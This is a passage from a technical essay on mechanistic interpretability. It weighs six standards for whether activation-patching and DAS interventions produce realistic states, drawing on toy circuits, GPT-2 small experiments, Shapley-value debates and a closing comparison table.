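
The simplest standard requires every value written into the network to come from a run on a real input. A researcher can check this before running the experiment, and the source input gives the copied value a meaning. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call such swaps *input-restricted interventions*, where the source run may itself include earlier swaps of the same kind. They say practitioners typically use the version of causal abstraction with this restriction.

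Both directions in GPT-2 small pass this standard, as do the 40 directions for factual recall. The mean-difference edits to B1 and B2 fail, although only the edit to B1 relies on the silent unit. Edits along the weekday curve also fail, even though their outputs are natural. The standard sorts interventions by where their values come from, so we learn little from it about what the network does with those values.

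This standard limits the size of a change, since a swap can't multiply a feature by fifteen unless the feature reaches that value on some real input. But it doesn't restrict the values left in place, so copying h₁ from A1 into A2 meets the standard even though it activates the silent unit.

### Nearness to real states

Under a second standard, a patched state is realistic if, taken as a whole, it is close to real activations or probable under their distribution. Researchers face the same problem with a model's inputs when they study *counterfactual explanations*, which describe how an input would have to differ for the model to decide otherwise, such as how much more a loan applicant would have to earn.

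A *proximity* constraint keeps the changed input close to the original, but the closest input that changes the decision might still be unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with 19 years of employment. To rule out such inputs, a *density* constraint requires inputs like the changed one to be common in the data, and a *manifold* constraint requires the changed input to lie on an estimate of the surface that the data occupy. Grant and colleagues cite methods that project changed features onto such a surface, and present their own loss as an alternative.

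Proximity to the base state is an especially weak standard of realism in activation space. In the ReLU circuit, even a tiny step from B2 along the mean difference changes the class and produces a state that no real input produces.

Distance from the nearest real state does no better in that circuit. By direct calculation, adding the mean difference to B1 and adding it to B2 both give states about 0.87 from the nearest real state. Copying h₁ from A1 into A2 and copying it into B2 both give states at a distance of 1. In each pair, the first intervention activates the silent unit and the second doesn't, so no threshold on distance can separate them. In the three-neuron network, the two disputed swaps rank differently depending on whether we measure distance to the nearest real state or to the intended one.

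Density as a standard also has a problem in high dimensions, because a normal distribution is densest at its mean, where real activations almost never lie. A fixed Mahalanobis threshold has the same problem.

Whether a state counts as realistic also depends on which inputs are used as the reference. In a dataset of European capitals, no input produces a state that combines Paris with a country other than France, but ordinary web text mentions Paris, Texas. Grant and colleagues use a narrow reference set. They formally define an intervention meant to produce class K as divergent if the resulting state lies outside the states that inputs of class K produce. By this definition, an edit meant to turn B1 into class A would be divergent if it left B1 unchanged, even though B1 is a real state.

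With a broad reference set, a state might count as on-manifold even though it belongs to an entirely different kind of text, while choosing a narrow set requires using the hypothesis to decide which inputs belong together. Neither choice is always right, so a claim that a state is on-manifold is incomplete unless the researcher specifies the reference inputs.

### Natural counterfactuals

Another way to keep a state realistic is to let more of it change. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) distinguishes two ways of imagining that a variable had a different value. An *interventional* counterfactual overrides the law that normally determines the variable and leaves earlier events as they were. A *backtracking* counterfactual keeps all the laws and attributes the different value to changed initial conditions. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally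 Compliant Explanations* (2023) uses backtracking to explain model decisions, with a probability density that favours initial conditions similar to the original ones.

Activation patching is interventional, because it overrides what a component would have computed. Running the network on an edited prompt is backtracking. The network always reaches the resulting state through its normal computation, but the edit may change the rest of the state as well as the part under study.

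Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, propose something in between. In their example, a bus brakes suddenly, Tom falls and injures Jerry, and the question is whether Jerry would have been hurt if Tom had stayed on his feet. An interventional counterfactual keeps the sudden braking but prevents the fall, a combination that may be physically impossible. A *natural counterfactual* can also change earlier events, for instance by having the driver brake more gently. Their optimisation method allows such changes only as far as a criterion of naturalness requires.

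Part of the motivation for natural counterfactuals doesn't carry over to activations. An earlier version of *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* argues that interventional counterfactuals easily fall outside the training data, where learned models' predictions become unreliable. A researcher who patches a network doesn't have to predict the result, because the network computes the exact output for any state. The difficulty is deciding what that output shows about how the network ordinarily operates.

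The idea can still be applied, but it can prevent an experiment from isolating one variable, as the ReLU circuit shows. Suppose we want h₁ to be 1 in state B2. The only real state with that value is A1, so a natural counterfactual must also change h₄ from 1 to 0. Unit 1 then reaches its ordinary value of 0.25 instead of 0.75, but the patched state is identical to the whole source state. Similarly, in the example of a city and its country, setting the city to Rome would also require changing the country to Italy, so the experiment would no longer show which of the two the answer depends on.

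### True to the model or true to the data

There is a good argument for producing states that never occur. In the three-neuron network, only a state in which the first and third units differ, such as (1, 0, 5), can show which of them the output depends on. Causal experiments often set variables to values or combinations never observed in order to separate causes that normally occur together.

Researchers who study *feature attribution*, which divides a model's prediction among its input features, have debated the same point. A common method uses *Shapley values*. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. If v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, adding feature i to S changes it by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

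As Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) explain in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, there are two main ways to define v(S). The *observational* version fills in the unknown features with values that tend to occur with the known ones. The *interventional* version breaks the dependence between the two groups, so it may evaluate the model at impossible combinations. For a linear model, interventional values have the simple form

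φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the weight of feature i, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its average. A feature with zero weight gets no credit.

For the three hidden units of the toy network, with an average input of zero, the interventional version gives all the credit, x, to the third unit. The observational version gives x/2 each to the first and third units, because either one alone predicts the output. This calculation is not in the paper. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference in real data. They trained a linear model to predict mortality without using body mass index, but observational values still gave it credit because it correlates with features the model did use.

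They argue that each version suits a different purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with their averages, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster than the observational one. The test favours the interventional ranking because it changes features without adjusting the ones correlated with them, as the interventional version assumes. In another experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking genes by their observational values identified more of the 40, because the fitted model had relied on some genes and ignored others that carried similar information.

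*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the disagreement as ongoing. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that, in risk management, models should not be evaluated at points that never occur in the data. A proposed compromise calculates the interventional quantity using only combinations on the data manifold. For swaps, the equivalent would be to keep only pairs of source and base whose mixed state is realistic. But if two coordinates are always equal, the only pairs left are those in which the swap changes nothing.

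Most mechanistic claims concern the model, so this debate supports allowing unreal combinations, but only of values that each feature really takes. Interventional Shapley values use such combinations, so the second unit of the toy network stays at zero and gets no credit. They therefore justify states like (1, 0, 5) but not (3, 2, 1). The comparison also takes the features as given. Income and age are separate quantities before anyone analyses the model, but the researcher chooses the axes of activation space.

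### Equality up to the nullspace

Under the third standard, a patched state counts as realistic if it differs from some real state only by a vector in the nullspace of the following weights, because such a difference doesn't affect the next computation.

Both disputed swaps in the toy network pass this test. The real state (5, 0, 5) differs from (1, 0, 5) by (4, 0, 0) and from (3, 2, 1) by (2, −2, 4). The output weights (0, 2, 1) map both differences to zero. Because the output is a single number, passing the test here means only that some real input gives the same output.

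Grant and colleagues point out that a nullspace change can be harmless to a whole matrix multiplication but still alter the individual products of weight and activation that make it up. These products separate the two swaps:

- in the real state (5, 0, 5), they are 0, 0 and 5;
- in (1, 0, 5), they are also 0, 0 and 5;
- in (3, 2, 1), they are 0, 4 and 1.

Requiring each product to match would accept the third unit and reject the disputed direction, as Makelov and colleagues want.

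But in the rotated axes from their appendix, the products for the real state are 5, 0 and 0. The state (3, 2, 1) has the same products, while (1, 0, 5) gives 1, 0 and 4. So the stricter test, like componentwise realism, depends on the choice of axes.

Applying this standard at W_out in GPT-2 small correctly rules out the MLP direction, because the patched layer writes a name-position signal that it hardly writes on real prompts. This check doesn't require a search for hidden units. No published measurement allows the same check on the residual direction.

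In the ReLU circuit, whether an edited state passes depends on which quantities we compare. After the mean-difference edit, B1 has the same score as the real state A2, so it passes if we compare scores, but it fails if we compare hidden units. The edited B2 passes on hidden units, which match those of A1, but fails on the products that enter them. Comparing scores is enough for a claim about the class, but a claim about which units produce the class requires comparing hidden units. Grant and colleagues make the same point about layers, arguing that a change that doesn't affect the final output can still undermine a claim about a computation in an earlier layer.

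### Staying within natural ranges

A fourth standard requires every unit to stay within its natural range, because hidden pathways are inactive on real inputs. It rejects the mean-difference edit to B1 and accepts the edit to B2. It also rejects the copy of h₁ from A1 into A2, and is the best standard so far at detecting the fault in that circuit.

Checking each unit's value separately does not detect new combinations of ordinary values, as Liu and Chen found with their planted pathways. A mixed state representing Rome in France could also pass if every unit had an ordinary value.

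The natural remedy seems to be to check the range along directions as well as units. Checking every direction amounts to testing whether a state lies in the convex hull of the real states. In the three-neuron network, that hull is part of the line (t, 0, t), so both disputed swaps fail. But averages of real states always pass, including the centre of the circle of months and the midpoint of the two class A states in the ReLU circuit.

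The full test is also too strict for samples of realistic size. In 768 dimensions, the hull of fewer than 769 activations has no volume, so a new real activation would almost certainly fall outside it. Researchers must therefore choose which directions to check, and they can miss a pathway along any other direction.

### Agreement with a larger real swap

The fifth standard compares effects instead of states. If a swap along one direction changes the output, copying the whole component from the same source should have a similar effect. The larger swap copies everything the smaller one does, along with the values that normally accompany it in that component.

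This standard rejects the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, because swapping the whole layer has a small effect of the opposite sign. It also rejects the factual-recall directions. The residual direction is less clear-cut, because its effect is about 14% larger than that of the whole residual vector, which makes it inflated under Tanyel and Ayvaz's definition. Allowing no excess would therefore rule out the direction with the best supporting evidence. A looser rule would accept it, but the method doesn't specify how much excess to allow.

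This test can also give the wrong answer when cancellation is real. If a component held two signals that cancel, as in the x − x + x reading, copying the whole component would change nothing, even though each signal would be part of the normal computation.

An edit can produce an effect of the right size through the wrong route. The mean-difference edit, acting through the silent unit, gives a score of 0.5, the same score as replacing B1 with the whole of A2. Agreement also stops being an independent check once a researcher trains DAS to produce it, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did.

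### New inputs and independent evidence

The last standard is that the effect holds on inputs not used in the search, and that other evidence shows the network ordinarily writes to and reads from the direction.

The first half of the standard detects overfitting. The MLP direction for name position meets it, but the factual-recall directions don't, because nobody tested them on a second fact. Meeting it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, which can respond just as reliably to new inputs.

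The second half distinguishes the two directions in GPT-2 small, because only the residual direction has independent evidence of both writing and reading. This evidence is strong because it doesn't depend only on whether the learned swap changes the answer.

This kind of evidence is also hard to obtain, because most models and tasks have no circuit analysis to compare with. The circuit analysis for name position itself relied on patching, so a fault shared by many interventions could affect both methods, and their agreement would not correct it.

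Comparisons with random networks need less prior knowledge. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses in the brain scan of a dead fish. The paper recommends repeating an interpretability analysis on controls, such as a network with random weights, one with a single block reinitialised or a partly trained checkpoint. With B random controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 controls are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05. The random MLP in the name-position experiment was a control of this kind.

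Even a result that survives such controls may not be unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to test every subset of neurons. In a network that computes exclusive-or, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found perfect IIA for two different algorithms, each in several places, without using a learned rotation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes more generally that a high IIA for one explanation doesn't rule out a high IIA for an incompatible one.

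### Realistic swaps that can support almost any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues show that the problem becomes much worse when the search isn't limited to rotations. They replace the rotation in DAS with a flexible invertible function φ. They apply φ to the base and source activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse to get the patched activation. The coordinates still come from real inputs.

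Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in layers that match the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

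Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task, some φ gives perfect agreement on all input-restricted interventions. The proof uses φ rather like a lookup table: each activation belongs to only one input, so φ can assign it the values that the algorithm's variables have on that input. After a swap, the inverse of φ can send the mixed coordinates to an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer for that swap. The function φ then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

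Requiring joint realism would not prevent this for swaps at a single layer. Suppose some real input gives the required answer. Activations close enough to the one that input produces will usually give the same answer, and an unrestricted φ can send the mixed coordinates to an unused point among them. Every patched state can then be as close to a real one as we like, with every unit near its value on that input. Such swaps would pass strict tests of distance and range without showing that the network uses the algorithm. This argument is not in the paper.

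The experiments show that researchers can find such functions in practice. One task was to judge whether two pairs of vectors match in the same way, meaning that the two vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. For a small MLP with random weights, the most complex φ reached an IIA above 80%. Another task was indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear φ, IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these random networks because they don't solve the tasks, so this evidence is purely empirical.

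An algorithm that copies the first input vector reached only about 50% on the matching task, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a φ with too little capacity. More importantly, the learned φ failed to generalise when the training and test sets for indirect object identification shared no names. A theorem that a function exists doesn't guarantee that training will find one that works on new inputs.

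Swapping a whole layer's activations between real inputs can expose the problem with the random-model result without a new test set. After the swap, the network gives the same answer it would normally give to the source input, and an untrained network hasn't learned to answer correctly. If IIA is far above the network's ordinary accuracy, φ has probably supplied some of the missing computation.

Limiting φ to linear functions helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, while IIA with a deep nonlinear φ was nearly perfect throughout. But linear IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, and the random MLP in GPT-2 small needed only one direction. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify treating the better match as evidence for linear representations. None of the tests of realism supplies the restriction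 on φ, so it has to come from other knowledge of how the network encodes information.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability claims are often at a higher level of Judea Pearl's three-level causal hierarchy than their evidence. At the first level, associational evidence shows that two things vary together. At the second, interventional evidence shows what happens on average when we change one of them. A counterfactual claim, at the third, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one.

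They place activation patching on the second level. Patching can show that changing a component is sufficient to change behaviour on the tested prompts, but it doesn't show that the component is necessary or that no other component could have the same effect.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They classified the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates", and they attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, so the figure is not an estimate of how many results are wrong.

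Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual claim has to specify what stays fixed. For example, a claim about what would have happened if the city had been Rome has to specify whether the country would still have been France. A researcher can run a network twice on exactly the same prompt, which is impossible with a patient in a drug trial, and get an answer for either choice. But rerunning the prompt doesn't show which choice the claim refers to, so placing patching on the second level is reasonable.

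The experiments on GPT-2 small support the claim that swapping one MLP direction lowers the model's preference for the right name. Realism doesn't need to be tested for that claim, only for the further claim that the model ordinarily uses this direction, and the evidence is against the further claim. Showing that the residual direction is the only place where name position matters would require ruling out alternatives, which none of the six standards does.

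The table applies each standard to five cases, treating each case as a claim about a normal mechanism. "Unknown" means that none of the studies discussed reports the necessary measurement.

| Standard | MLP direction, name position | Residual direction, name position | MLP directions, factual recall | Mean difference added to B1 | Nonlinear φ, untrained Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verdict from all the evidence* | *Reject* | *Accept* | *Unsupported* | *Reject* | *Reject* |
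| Copied values are real | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Whole state is near real ones | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the threshold | Unknown |
| Real up to the nullspace | Fails at W_out | Unknown | Unknown | Passes on score, fails on units | Unknown |
| Natural ranges | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fails | Unknown |
| Agrees with a larger real swap | Fails | Passes if some excess is allowed | Fails | Passes, compared with A2 | Fails |
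| Holds on new inputs | Passes | Passes | Untested | Fails in some contexts | φ fails on new names |
| Matches evidence on writing and reading | Fails | Passes | Unknown | Fails | Fails: nothing learned |
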